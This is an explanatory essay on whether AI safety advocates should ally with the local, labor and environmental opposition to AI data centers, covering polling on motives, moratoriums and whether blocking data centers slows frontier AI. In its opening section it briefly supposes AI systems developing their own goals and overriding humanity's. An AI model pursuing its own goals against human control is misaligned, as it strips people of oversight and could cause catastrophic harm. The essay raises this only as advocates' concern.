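# Whether AI safety advocates should ally with local and labor opposition to the AI buildout

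## The two camps and the question between them

AI safety advocates worry mainly about catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence, either because humans use it to kill on a large scale or because humans lose control of it. They are few, and far more people, especially in the United States, oppose the AI buildout (the construction of data centers, power supply and related infrastructure for AI) or fear for their jobs and creative work. The two camps formed separately and worry about mostly different things, but they oppose the same few companies. In 2025 and 2026, whether to ally with the larger camp became a serious dispute among safety advocates. By the end of 2026, some had stopped debating the question and formed alliances.

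### What safety advocates fear

Andy Masley, a writer known for correcting exaggerated claims about AI's environmental footprint, is also very worried about advanced AI and names four ways it could go wrong. People could use it maliciously, since commanding hundreds of thousands of genius-level agents might be something like having nuclear weapons. Society could come to run on AI processes that humans can't follow, much as nobody fully follows the market, until humans were no longer really in charge. AI could allow an extreme concentration of power and lock in a totalitarian world government. Or AI systems could develop their own goals and override ours, with no more malice than a construction crew has toward the ants on its site. Masley doesn't claim to know how likely any of this is, and thinks smart people disagree about the facts that would settle it.

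Advocates call the worst of these outcomes existential risks, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of control over humanity's future. Much of their campaigning concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Nobody has announced such a system, but several companies are openly trying to build one.

These fears gained standing within a few months. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported that most AI experts in academia and industry saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the species. *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, a campaign page by the protest group Irreplaceable, collects warnings that came from inside the leading labs in one week that September. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety testing team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans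 within the next decade at more than 10%. Leo Gao, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that AI might kill everyone. The chief executives of both companies called for a slower pace or warned of losing control. The campaign selected these quotations, so they don't show what the average researcher believes, but they make it hard to keep calling the fear fringe.

Many people who dislike AI companies were suspicious of those warnings. In *How the stories about all-powerful AI are swallowing the world*, Brian Merchant (2026) argued that the extinction story was winning out and would position Anthropic and OpenAI for maximum profit. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, took a different view in *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). Anyone proposing an alliance has to address both reactions, because both are common among the prospective allies.

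### Experts and campaigners

For about a decade, safety advocates mostly avoided mass politics. Wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously and training people who went to work in AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls this approach an "inside game". Its advocates wanted model regulation, meaning rules on AI systems and their developers, such as testing or incident-reporting requirements, as distinct from rules on buildings.

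Safety advocates' work with policymakers got results. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required some transparency from developers. Britain set up an AI Security Institute and hired technical staff away from leading labs to evaluate models. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, included requirements for red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. But these wins were easy to reverse. The Trump administration rescinded Biden's order and the EU moved to dilute and delay its own law, and neither measure had an organized public to defend it.

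Other advocates campaign in the open. PauseAI, which has branches in several countries, wants to halt the development of the most advanced systems. Felix de Simone, organizing director of its American branch, told Transformer that the branch accepts anyone worried about AI for any reason, as long as they support the group's proposed solutions. Stop the AI Race protests at AI companies. In July 2026, hundreds of people carried both groups' banners from OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hunter (2026) photographed the march in *Hundreds protest at Open AI, Anthropic offices in San Francisco*. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, tries to reach people through online video. The videos on its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total across 2025 and early 2026, while a single paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million.

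AI safety protests have been small for a movement that believes everyone's life is at stake. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reports that about two dozen people attended the September 2026 rally outside the software conference. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that PauseAI drew around 1,000 people to London on November 21 and described the rally as its largest to date, though Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* put attendance in the hundreds. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has offered one explanation for low turnout, that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

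Experts and campaigners have become harder to tell apart. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, now pays for online videos, and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, spun out a conservative anti-AI group called Humans First, whose chair is a former Tea Party leader, the Miami Herald reported. The distinction still matters when choosing allies, because someone whose influence depends on the trust of officials and engineers has more to lose from a bad ally than someone trying to organize a large protest.

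### Why buildings matter to people worried about software

Advanced AI needs computing capacity, or compute, for both training and inference. Training produces a model by running vast amounts of data through a network of adjustable numbers and changing those numbers a little at a time until the network performs well. Inference is running the finished model each time a user asks it a question or gives it a task. Both require specialized chips, which are housed in data centers.

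Safety advocates care most about the training of the most capable models, since that is where most of the dangerous new abilities appear. Masley estimates that this training happens at perhaps a dozen campuses. Inference is spread much more widely, so an ordinary data center that draws protests may well have little to do with what safety advocates fear.

A data center gives opponents of AI a physical site to contest, which an algorithm does not. *The data center fight is going global* (Waging Nonviolence, 2026) points out that a data center cannot be built until local officials have settled its planning, zoning and water supply, and people can object to each of those decisions. In *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier suggests that for some people, opposing a data center may feel like the only tangible way to register disapproval of AI.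 He also suspects that the companies are content with this, since they can absorb the loss of many proposals.

Schneier estimates that American companies are spending about three-quarters of a trillion dollars on data center infrastructure in 2026. The largest facilities often cover several football fields, and people who live nearby usually notice them.

### The possible allies

Local residents are the core of the opposition. According to the Brookings think tank's commentary *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026), hundreds of groups have formed in rural, urban and suburban areas, and they cross party lines. Many want a moratorium, a temporary legal halt on building data centers.

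Environmental groups do much of the national organizing. Yoder (2026), in *Climate activists take on a new foe*, found that with climate policy stalled, the climate movement was gaining new momentum from local fights over facilities that use large amounts of electricity.

Unions are on both sides. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) describes a split between blue-collar and white-collar workers, because construction unions build the data centers that other workers fear will eliminate their jobs. Nichols's *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (2026) reports that in September 2026 some unions joined AI companies in a group formed for the data center fight.

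Artists have opposed AI for longer than most other groups. Hollywood's writers and actors struck in 2023, partly to win safeguards against AI-generated scripts and digital copies of performers.

Hardly any of these people started out worrying about extinction. Research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among potential concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. The result is easier to believe because the foundation had reason to hope for a different one.

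An alliance between AI safety advocates and these opponents could take several forms. The weakest is keeping quiet about disagreements, as when people ask Masley, who also fears AI, why he doesn't just nod along to false claims about data centers. A stronger form is a joint statement, such as *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute signed alongside the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the American Federation of Teachers. Groups can also share a day of protest, lend each other staff or campaign for each other's bills. The strongest form is a shared organization. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labor unions created Irreplaceable, the group behind the page of lab warnings. Its *Our Plan* aims to turn anger over data centers, electric bills and layoffs into federal legislation that also draws "a hard line against catastrophic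 risk". An argument against that kind of merger may not apply to a joint letter, but people on both sides of the dispute often don't say which form they mean.

### How the question became pressing

In June 2025, AI safety advocates had little organized opposition to ally with. *Where is the AI safety movement?*, an essay by the research group Social Change Lab in Waging Nonviolence, found scattered resistance to AI but no mass movement. It described people as "more infatuated with AI than fearful of it". That description was fair at the time but out of date within about a year.

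- December 8, 2025: Food & Water Watch, an environmental advocacy group, calls for a national moratorium on data centers, a date that Truthout's *As towns and cities fight off data centers* records. More than 230 organizations signed its letter to Congress, according to Gurley (2025), in *Demands for data center moratoriums surge*.
- January 2026: Vael Gates founds Humans in Control, a safety group that sets out to organize the general public before the 2028 presidential election.
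- July 18, 2026: Opponents of data centers hold protests across the United States. By the end of the month at least 100 localities had approved moratoriums, and New York had become the first state to impose one, pausing environmental permits for facilities that use 50 megawatts or more.
- September 8–14, 2026: Staff and chief executives at Anthropic and OpenAI issue the warnings about catastrophe. Days later, campaigners took the 10% figure to Downing Street, as IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported.
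- October 20, 2026: Irreplaceable leads a national walkout to "freeze AI". Its partners include Stop the AI Race and Humans in Control, and also National Nurses United, Food & Water Watch and the climate group Sunrise Movement.
- December 5, 2026: Extinction Rebellion, a climate group, and Pull The Plug UK lead hundreds of people through London to demand state controls on both AI expansion and data center growth.

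Opposition to the buildout spread from town meetings to statehouses and Congress, where Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause large AI data centers until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. Meanwhile, safety advocates were concluding that they had too little political power. Humans in Control calls political will the main bottleneck and doubts that companies' voluntary safeguards will be enough for the most serious risks, though it concedes that grassroots pressure alone would not win the international agreement it wants. In August 2026, Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, replaced its founder as director. Humans in Control now talks about jobs, data centers, child safety and scams as well as catastrophe.

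Campaign money gave safety advocates another reason to seek allies. A network of political committees called Leading the Future started with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the AI industry and oppose the others. Safety advocates have rich donors too, but few voters who would punish a politician on their behalf, while opponents of data centers have voters in nearly every state. A commenter in *Why not take the AI fight to the ground*, a discussion on LessWrong, a forum popular with safety advocates, argued that ordinary people had found the place where they actually had power and were "just outperforming rationalists here and we should join them".

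The October walkout gives some idea of what joining looks like. It included rallies across 50 cities and college campuses, a reach no safety group had on its own. But KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) reported about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's San Francisco office. Some of their signs read "Water For People, Not Data Centers", and an organizer from Stop the AI Race spoke.

Some safety advocates see that scene as the beginning of a real constituency, while others see it as an example of the problem with a broad alliance. The researcher Anton Leicht has argued that other interests would take over a popular movement and confuse the policy debate with misguided proposals, and that reasonable organizations would suffer from "association with perceived crackpot protesters". Minh Nguyen, who left climate activism for AI safety, told Transformer that passionate people who misunderstand the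 situation would overwhelm a broad anti-AI alliance, and gave the dispute over data centers' water use as an example. De Simone favors a broad alliance but worries that AI will become as partisan an issue as climate change.

The proposed alliance would give safety advocates political power, in the form of voters, organizers and local victories that they have never been able to produce alone. In exchange, their demand would lose some of its coherence and could end up as one item on a long list. They would also lose some credibility if their allies made false claims about water or electricity, and they would take on their allies' reputations and enemies. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much of the power they could direct at the dangers they care about, and on how much they would actually lose.

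## Why people oppose data centers

Safety advocates can turn this opposition against dangerous AI only if opponents of data centers worry about dangerous AI, or might come to. Pollsters have established through many surveys since 2025 that most Americans don't want a data center nearby and that opinion shifted within about a year, but the reasons are much harder to determine from polls.

### How fast opinion turned

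The clearest record of opposition comes from Heatmap, a climate and energy news site that has repeatedly asked registered voters, in the same words each time, whether they would support or oppose a new data center near where they live. In August 2025, 43% were in support and 42% were opposed, Pluribus News reported. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports that opposition rose to 51% in February 2026, about 71% in May and 75% in August.

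For the August survey, the polling firm Embold Research texted voters in every state a link to an online questionnaire, and 2,045 answered. More than six in ten said they would strongly oppose a data center, while the share who would strongly support one had fallen from 13% to 4% in a year. Opponents outnumbered supporters by 75 points among Democrats, 63 among rural voters, and 43 among Republicans. In the next survey, in October, support rose for the first time in more than a year, according to Heatmap News' *The No. 1 Reason Americans Would Support a Data Center* (2026), but opposition was still above 70%.

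Other pollsters have found less opposition. The communications firm Milltown Partners surveyed 6,872 registered voters between May 10 and May 20, and Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reported that 38% would support a data center nearby and 34% would oppose one. That opposition is 37 points lower than Heatmap measured in the same month. Milltown recruited people from online panels and oversampled five states with current projects, but neither choice obviously explains the gap. Politico's *Poll* (2026) specified a distance of three miles and found 50% opposed in October. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania let people say they neither supported nor opposed a local data center, and a quarter did.

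A campaign therefore couldn't count on 75% opposition, but the upward trend is more solid. Three pollsters repeated their own questions, and all three saw opposition jump. Politico's figure was up from 28% in January, and Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* records a rise from 49% in early spring to 61% in early summer.

Axios reported that only 8% of opponents in the Milltown survey knew of a data center near their home. Fortune (2026) gives the same 8% as a share of everyone surveyed, and adds that 23% thought there might be one nearby. Under either description, most opponents have never lived near a data center. The survey also found that 49% favored a moratorium, while 34% would oppose a data center near them. Some people apparently want a general halt but don't object to a local project, the reverse of the usual "not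 in my backyard" complaint.

### The reasons people give

The best evidence on motives comes from Gallup, because it let people answer in their own words. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports two Gallup surveys. In March 2026, interviewers asked Americans whether they would favor or oppose building a data center in their area to support AI technology. Seventy-one percent were opposed, compared with 53% who opposed a local nuclear power plant. In April, Gallup asked members of its web panel to explain their position and sorted the explanations into categories. The Washington Times (2026) and the news site Zeale published the percentage of opponents in each category.

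| Reason for opposing a local data center | Share of opponents |
|---|---|
| Use of resources, such as water and energy | 50% |
| Quality of life | 22% |
| Cost of living | 20% |
| Pollution | 16% |
| Economic impacts | 14% |
| Negative views of AI | 14% |
| Specific AI concerns, such as misuse, ethics, privacy and overreliance | 13% |

Commentators have used this list to put the share of opposition that concerns AI at 14%, 27% or as much as 41%. They disagree because one person can give several reasons. Many people did, since the seven categories add up to 149%.

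Two of Gallup's categories mention AI by name: 14% of opponents expressed a negative view of AI, and 13% expressed a specific concern about it. Gallup hasn't published how many did both, so the share who did at least one could be anywhere from 14%, if everyone with a specific concern also expressed a negative view, to 27%, if no one did both.

The 41% ceiling probably comes from adding the 14% who mentioned economic impacts. Including them has some justification, since Zeale reports that 12% of opponents worried about jobs or AI replacing workers. But the total reaches 41% only if nobody gave more than one of the three reasons and every economic worry was about AI. The second assumption is unlikely, and the first is nearly impossible because so many people gave multiple answers.

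Masley prefers the range of 14% to 27% and concludes that at least three-quarters of opponents never mentioned AI, which is slightly too strong. The top of that range leaves 73%, and the figure drops to about 61% if everyone worried about jobs was thinking of automation and named nothing else about AI. Still, a clear majority of opponents could write whatever they wanted and didn't write about AI.

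The share with safety advocates' concerns is smaller still, because the 27% includes people who dislike AI for producing junk or who worry about privacy but don't fear a catastrophe. Gallup has no separate category for extinction or loss of control. But even 14% of opponents is a lot of people. If opposition was the same in April as in March, 10% to 19% of American adults, or tens of millions of people, oppose a local data center and volunteer AI itself as a reason. By comparison, PauseAI's largest rally drew about a thousand people.

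Surveys that offer a list of reasons mostly confirm that local harms come first, but they miss any reason not on the list. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* (2026) describes a January survey of 8,512 adults, who rated data centers' effects in five areas. Many more people called data centers mostly bad than mostly good for the environment (39% to 4%), home energy costs (38% to 6%) and the quality of life of people nearby (30% to 6%). More people gave positive than negative answers on local jobs and tax revenue. The five areas didn't include the risks of AI.

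Asking people to rate a list of concerns can also make all of them look important. *Data Center National Polling* (2026), from ARI, an advocacy group that works on AI policy, presents a July survey in which voters rated six possible effects of data center construction. At least 73% were concerned about each effect, including 77% for electricity bills, taxpayer subsidies and deals made without public input, and 73% for noise. When people agree with everything a pollster suggests, the ranking is weak evidence of what moved them. Forcing people to choose one concern can make the others look unimportant. In a Caltech survey, 27% named water use as their major concern, 12% groundwater contamination and 5% noise.

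The National Security Institute at the University of Virginia surveyed more than 3,200 adults, 65% of whom opposed a data center in their area. Its *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) reports that when opponents explained their views in their own words, the words they used most were "water", "resources" and "environment". When asked how far each of five factors, including AI development, had influenced their judgment, close to 80% of opponents said that all five had played a part. So most opponents will say that AI mattered to them when a researcher asks about it, but most won't mention it otherwise. AI could be a background worry that people take for granted, or people may just be agreeable when they fill in surveys.

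### Do people mean what they say?

Masley thinks people oppose data centers because of beliefs about them that are sincere but often mistaken. For years, trusted news outlets ran stories about strange new buildings that used disturbing amounts of water and power. The stories spread on social media and were widely accepted by the time the buildout accelerated and data centers began to appear in more towns. Masley says commentators of every persuasion, including fellow safety advocates, prefer to imagine that the public secretly agrees with them. Masley admits to having an interest too, after spending a lot of time correcting claims about data centers.

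A competing explanation is that people turn against a project first and cite water, bills and noise afterward. On this account, a data center combines several things people distrust, including AI, big technology firms, big money and new construction of any kind, and offers few permanent jobs in return. People who hold this view note that transmission lines also meet fierce resistance, although they do very little harm to anyone nearby. Schneier suspects that people fight data centers because they have no other tangible way to object to AI, but this leaves open what their objection is about.

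If Masley is right, opposition should follow news about the buildings, solving a data center's water and power problems should win people over, and people should not object to the same companies' other buildings. If the rival account is right, reassurance and money should do little to reduce opposition, people should object more to an AI data center than to a similar building used for something else, and those who distrust AI most should be the most opposed.

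The evidence on timing favors Masley. Opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points in Annenberg's surveys, while views of AI barely changed. In the summer, 39% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade, statistically no different from the spring. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. Concern about AI's environmental effects did grow over the year, according to a poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, reported in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). We would expect these results if people were forming beliefs, accurate or not, about the data centers themselves.

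Annenberg also found that 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. But the two groups opposed data centers at nearly the same rate, 64% and 60%. If distrust of AI were the main cause of that opposition, heavy users should be much less opposed. Use is only a rough stand-in for distrust, and heavy users may still fear for their jobs, but this is the strongest single result against the idea that people oppose data centers as a proxy for AI.

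Many Republicans also evidently want AI development to continue but don't want a data center near their homes. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) cites a CNBC poll in which nearly 55% of MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on rules, and 27% wanted a pause. Only 29% would support a data center within 10 miles of home.

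Masley uses Amazon to argue that the backlash isn't about big technology firms either. Only 8% of Americans strongly disapprove of the company, and its warehouses are popular even though they are large and change how a town shops far more than data centers do. The think tank ITIF, which wants more data centers, commissioned a poll in August 2026 that compared ten kinds of development. Warehouses had 21 points more support than opposition, and data centers had 20 points more opposition than support. These results make it unlikely that the backlash is a general revolt against technology companies or large, ugly buildings. They don't rule out AI as the cause, because warehouses aren't AI facilities.

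There is better evidence for the rival account, that people object to AI itself. In Heatmap's October poll, people were much more favorable to a data center for streaming, online banking and GPS than to one for AI. Masley has noticed the same gap in other polling and suggests that it exists because AI data centers tend to be far larger and people know it. That may be so, and a poll that held size constant would show whether it is.

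A University of Virginia team ran a randomized experiment comparing data centers with distribution warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people weigh the pros and cons of the other three facilities, but that with data centers they "are passing judgment on the AI industry at large". Researchers at Harvard's Salata Institute had reached nearly the opposite conclusion from a November 2025 survey of 1,000 people, which compared a data center with a petrochemical facility, a car factory and a warehouse. They found that Americans judged the data center like any other big industrial project. The two findings could both be right because they come from different times. In late 2025 opinion was still divided and many people had barely thought about data centers, but by mid-2026 data centers had become a symbol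 of the AI industry.

Offers of money should also help to distinguish the accounts, since a payment can make up for higher bills or noise. Heatmap News' *Data Center Developers Can't Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reports that, in an October 2026 survey of 2,500 registered voters, a majority said no one-time payment would get them to accept a data center nearby. When a developer in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, offered residents $10,000 each, some compared it to a bribe. A University of Virginia survey in June found people more willing to accept compensation. The median person who didn't already support a data center would have accepted a $10,000 tax rebate, though 22% wanted more than $1 million. Refusing cash looks like a matter of principle or distrust, as the rival account predicts, but a person who sincerely believes that a data center will dry up the well might refuse it too.

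Better engineering seems to win some people over. *AI Data Center Research Brief* (2026), from the environmental advocacy group Climate Power, reports that Americans opposed data centers running on fossil fuels by 16 points and supported ones running on clean energy by 25. A gap that large suggests that concern about the source of electricity isn't just an excuse. The brief dates from February, before most of the rise in opposition, and respondents may since have stopped believing promises of clean energy. Third Way, a center-left think tank, found that people don't trust technology companies or the government to protect their interests. Masley cited a survey in which learning about recycled water seemed to raise support by 31 points, but withdrew the claim after a reader noticed that 31% was the share of people who had become more favorable by any amount.

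Two other facts don't help decide between these explanations. Some opponents live nowhere near a data center, but they could be reacting either to AI or to news coverage. Pew found that 67% of people who had heard a lot about data centers called them bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. Coverage may have persuaded those who had heard a lot, or people who already disliked data centers may have read more about them.

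Masley probably has the better explanation of why opposition rose when it did, and the rival account explains why it is so hard to talk people out of it. The reasons people give can't settle how much weight each explanation deserves, partly because people often misjudge their own motives. Udinmwen (2026), in *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S*, reports that 90% of public comments on data centers at hundreds of local government meetings were negative, with water and power the main concerns. But a planning board has authority over water, not superintelligence, so a resident who opposed a data center out of fear of AI would still have a practical reason to talk about water.

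Neither account is evidence of a hidden majority for AI safety, so the dispute matters less for an alliance than it first appears. Distrust of AI companies is closer to safety advocates' concerns than fear of higher bills is, but people can distrust the companies and still think AI is overhyped rubbish. The accounts differ in practice on how long the opposition would last. Sincere worries about water and power could fade if developers fixed the problems or took their projects elsewhere, but distrust would remain in either case. Masley adds that people's motives are unclear enough, even to themselves, that politicians might convince them the fight was always about something else. Safety advocates could try the same thing, though Masley thinks it would be a mistake to assume the secret motive is already there.

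### What environmental groups ask for

Organized groups' reasons are easier to identify than individuals' because the groups publish their demands. In a December 2025 letter to Congress, Food & Water Watch asked for a national moratorium until regulations could protect communities, the environment and public health. The group mainly cited energy demand, fossil fuel pollution, water and electricity prices. It listed lost jobs, social instability and economic concentration caused by AI as aggravating factors, but did not mention extinction or loss of control.

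Local coalitions against data centers have similar priorities. In Murdock, Nebraska, a town of about 275 people, conservative farmers and the state chapter of the Sierra Club filled the firehouse to argue with labor leaders over proposed data centers. A separate report by Fortune (2026) lists their worries as farmland, water supplies, electricity bills and the power of massive corporations over small towns. Only the last has much in common with what safety advocates fear, and it concerns who benefits and who decides.

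The conditions for ending a moratorium are a good guide to what its backers want. NationofChange describes an Oklahoma bill that would stop construction until November 2029 while a state commission studies water supply, utility rates, property values and siting. New York's pause on environmental permits lasts up to a year while officials prepare an environmental impact statement. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, wants regulators to charge data centers for their own grid connections instead of spreading the cost across all customers. A developer could meet all of these demands and still train any model it wanted. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill is different because it ties the end of its pause to AI legislation.

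Concern about catastrophic risk has reached some environmental groups through coalitions such as the one behind Irreplaceable's October walkout. Joining a one-day protest commits a group to much less than changing its own demands would, and Food & Water Watch's central demand is still a halt to data center construction.

Environmental groups may also disagree about what would satisfy them. Some want a pause on all new data centers, while Climate Power's polling suggests a compromise in which companies could build as much as they like if the electricity is clean. Safety advocates would gain nothing from that compromise, because clean electricity doesn't make AI models less dangerous.

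## Whether blocking data centers slows dangerous AI

People who block a data center to protect their water could unintentionally slow dangerous AI by depriving an AI company of compute, and safety advocates who want a slower race might not care about the motive. But a refused permit slows dangerous AI only if several other things happen. The developer has to give up the project instead of building it somewhere else. The AI industry has to end up with less compute, not just the same chips in a different building. Some of the lost compute has to be what would have trained the most capable models. Finally, the shortage has to limit what those models can do. The effect can shrink at each step, and local bans have little effect to begin with.

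### How much construction moratoriums stop

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centers, checked local moratoriums in the fall of 2026 against the projects they were supposed to stop. According to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, the moratoriums covered areas with about 21 gigawatts of planned capacity, but the firm expected delays to only 2.3 gigawatts. Usually the moratorium did not cover the project's site or the permit it needed, or would expire before the developer needed the approval. The firm forecast that 38 gigawatts would come online in 2027.

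These figures probably understate what opponents have achieved. They cover only places with moratoriums, so they would miss a project that a developer dropped after protests in a place without one. They also leave out Texas, where the state has stopped issuing some approvals.

The Texas freeze is a much bigger threat to the buildout than any town's ban. Governor Greg Abbott paused new grid approvals in August 2026 and extended the pause to state environmental permits in September. Just before the November election, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, a SemiAnalysis report (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026), called a long freeze in Texas the biggest risk to its forecast, because the state accounted for close to 30% of the new American capacity it projected for 2028. Abbott then lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium until the legislature passes new rules. If approvals stay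 on hold through the regular session, which ends in May 2027, the freeze will last about eight months. If they resume only when new rules take effect, it could last nearly a year.

*Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026) counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause. Those states have 158.6 gigawatts of planned capacity, 41% of the national total. That implies about 387 gigawatts nationwide, roughly six times what SemiAnalysis expects the country to add in 2028, so much of it is years away or may never be built. The governors also promised pauses, not bans. In Ohio, Amy Acton wants data centers to use union labor, cover all their utility costs and bring their own energy. These conditions are expensive, but a rich company can meet them and build.

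Most pauses also don't stop projects that developers have already started, a point Brookings makes about moratoriums in general. Barkin and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the capacity due in 2027 in the top 20 states was already under construction, so any real shortage would begin in 2028 or later. That would be little help to a safety advocate who expects the most dangerous systems before then.

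### Where blocked projects go

Supporters and critics of moratoriums agree that local opposition leads some developers to build elsewhere. The AI Now Institute, a research group, writes in *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* that some developers respond to local bans by going to neighboring districts with weaker protections. It cites a project that moved across the state line after meeting resistance in Memphis. The institute sees such moves as a reason for a national moratorium, but they lead critics such as Masley to expect little from the whole movement.

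Masley argues that a training data center mostly needs power and empty land, and that America has plenty of both. All the data center buildings in the world in 2028 would take up about as much space as Disney World. Power is harder to find than land, but when one county rejects a project, others usually compete for it. Masley has the impression that the big AI companies mostly go elsewhere rather than fight local opposition.

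Some developers contest a refusal instead of leaving. *What to Do With a Data Center Pause* (Hendrix, 2026) notes that residents of Saline Township, Michigan, opposed a planned $7 billion data center on farmland because they feared for their electricity rates and water supply. The township rejected the project, but the developer sued and the project went ahead. So even a formal refusal may not last. One case can't show how often this happens, but a small local government has obvious reasons to avoid a long lawsuit against a company that can afford one.

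Developers have a strong incentive to get around obstacles quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, modeled the finances of data centers in different countries and found that the time it takes to get one running matters more than energy prices or tax breaks. It estimated that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its lifetime. At that rate, a one-gigawatt campus would lose more than $5 billion. A developer facing that loss will look for another site, in another country if necessary. But starting again elsewhere also takes time, so a project that moves may still be delayed.

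Singapore is the usual example of a ban that pushed construction abroad. It paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022 over concerns about energy and land. Nat Purser, a policy advocate at Public Knowledge, writes in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* that the region's buildout continued as Microsoft, Google and Amazon committed billions of dollars across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Purser expects the same to happen under an American moratorium.

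I would be careful with that comparison.

 

Singapore is a single city with close neighbors, and its pause came before the AI boom made power scarce worldwide. The region might also have built just as much without the pause. Singapore's experience is better evidence about a ban in one American state, which also has close neighbors, than about a nationwide ban.

The Gulf states are the other likely destination, since they see AI infrastructure as their economic future after oil. Saudi Arabia has set aside $40 billion for AI investments. But the projection Purser cites has capacity across the whole Middle East growing from 1 gigawatt to 3.3 gigawatts over five years, while SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add 62 gigawatts in 2028 alone. The Gulf would surely raise its plans if American demand arrived, but on these numbers it could replace only a small fraction of the capacity lost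 to a national halt any time soon.

Relocation also gets harder as more places block data centers. A company turned away by one county can try the next, but if Texas, Georgia and Ohio all block construction, it has to compete with every other company turned away there for the power available elsewhere. Most of the evidence that blocked projects just move comes from a period when few places were blocking them.

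### Training and inference

When compute is scarce, AI companies can choose to serve fewer users, run fewer experiments or train smaller models. Safety advocates would much prefer that they train smaller models.

Blocking data centers probably won't slow dangerous AI at first. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, finds that if a lab's total compute grows more slowly, the lab could still increase the compute behind its largest training runs fivefold a year for another one to two years by giving training a bigger share. After that, the growth of training compute has to slow too. The shortage may affect the lab's experiments earlier. The lab needs those experiments to discover better training methods, so Epoch AI expects progress to slow as a result.

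Masley adds that opponents have mostly blocked data centers not meant for training frontier models, and knows of no case in which they have blocked a frontier training campus. Companies often build these campuses far from large numbers of angry neighbors, though xAI's Colossus in Memphis is an exception.

MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, expect companies to cut training instead. In their view, OpenAI and Anthropic are in a prisoner's dilemma, each spending enormous sums on new models for fear that the other will. Scarcer data centers would make training more expensive for both and make a rival's next model less likely to take away customers. Both could then spend less on training and put their compute into inference, which brings in revenue. As evidence that customers don't need ever-larger models, they cite spending on Fable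 5, Anthropic's largest and priciest model, which has leveled off at about 11% of revenue from the company's tools.

This would be good news for safety advocates, but it depends on the companies wanting a way out of the race. A lab that thinks its next model will give it a lasting lead has a strong reason to protect training and let its customers wait. Scarcity might make the lead more valuable. Epoch AI's account seems more likely for the first year or two. Over a longer period, MacCarthy and Klaus have a better case, because inference pays for training and investors were already nervous about whether it would earn enough. The research firm Gartner estimated in October that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn $3.6 trillion in related revenue.

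Some inference also speeds up the development of the next model, because AI companies use finished models to write code and help with research. A shortage that affected only inference could therefore still slow development a little.

### How long the delay would be

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who argues that AI is a "normal technology", estimates that a one-year ban on data centers in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. Masley, who cites the estimate, says one of its assumptions is that none of the blocked data centers are built elsewhere. Masley calls this "pretty unrealistic", and building any of them elsewhere would shorten the delay.

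A simple calculation shows how a ban could have such a small effect. It is only an illustration, and Narayanan may have worked differently. Suppose the world's AI compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, and a ban removes a fraction *f* of it. The delay is the time that normal growth takes to make up the loss:

delay in years = ln(1 / (1 − *f*)) / ln(*g*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For *g*, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If sales kept up that pace, total compute would eventually grow at about the same rate.

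| Compute blocked | Delay if nobody rebuilds it | Delay if developers rebuild nine tenths elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 days | 10 hours |
| 10% | 6 weeks | 4 days |
| 50% | 9 months | 3 weeks |

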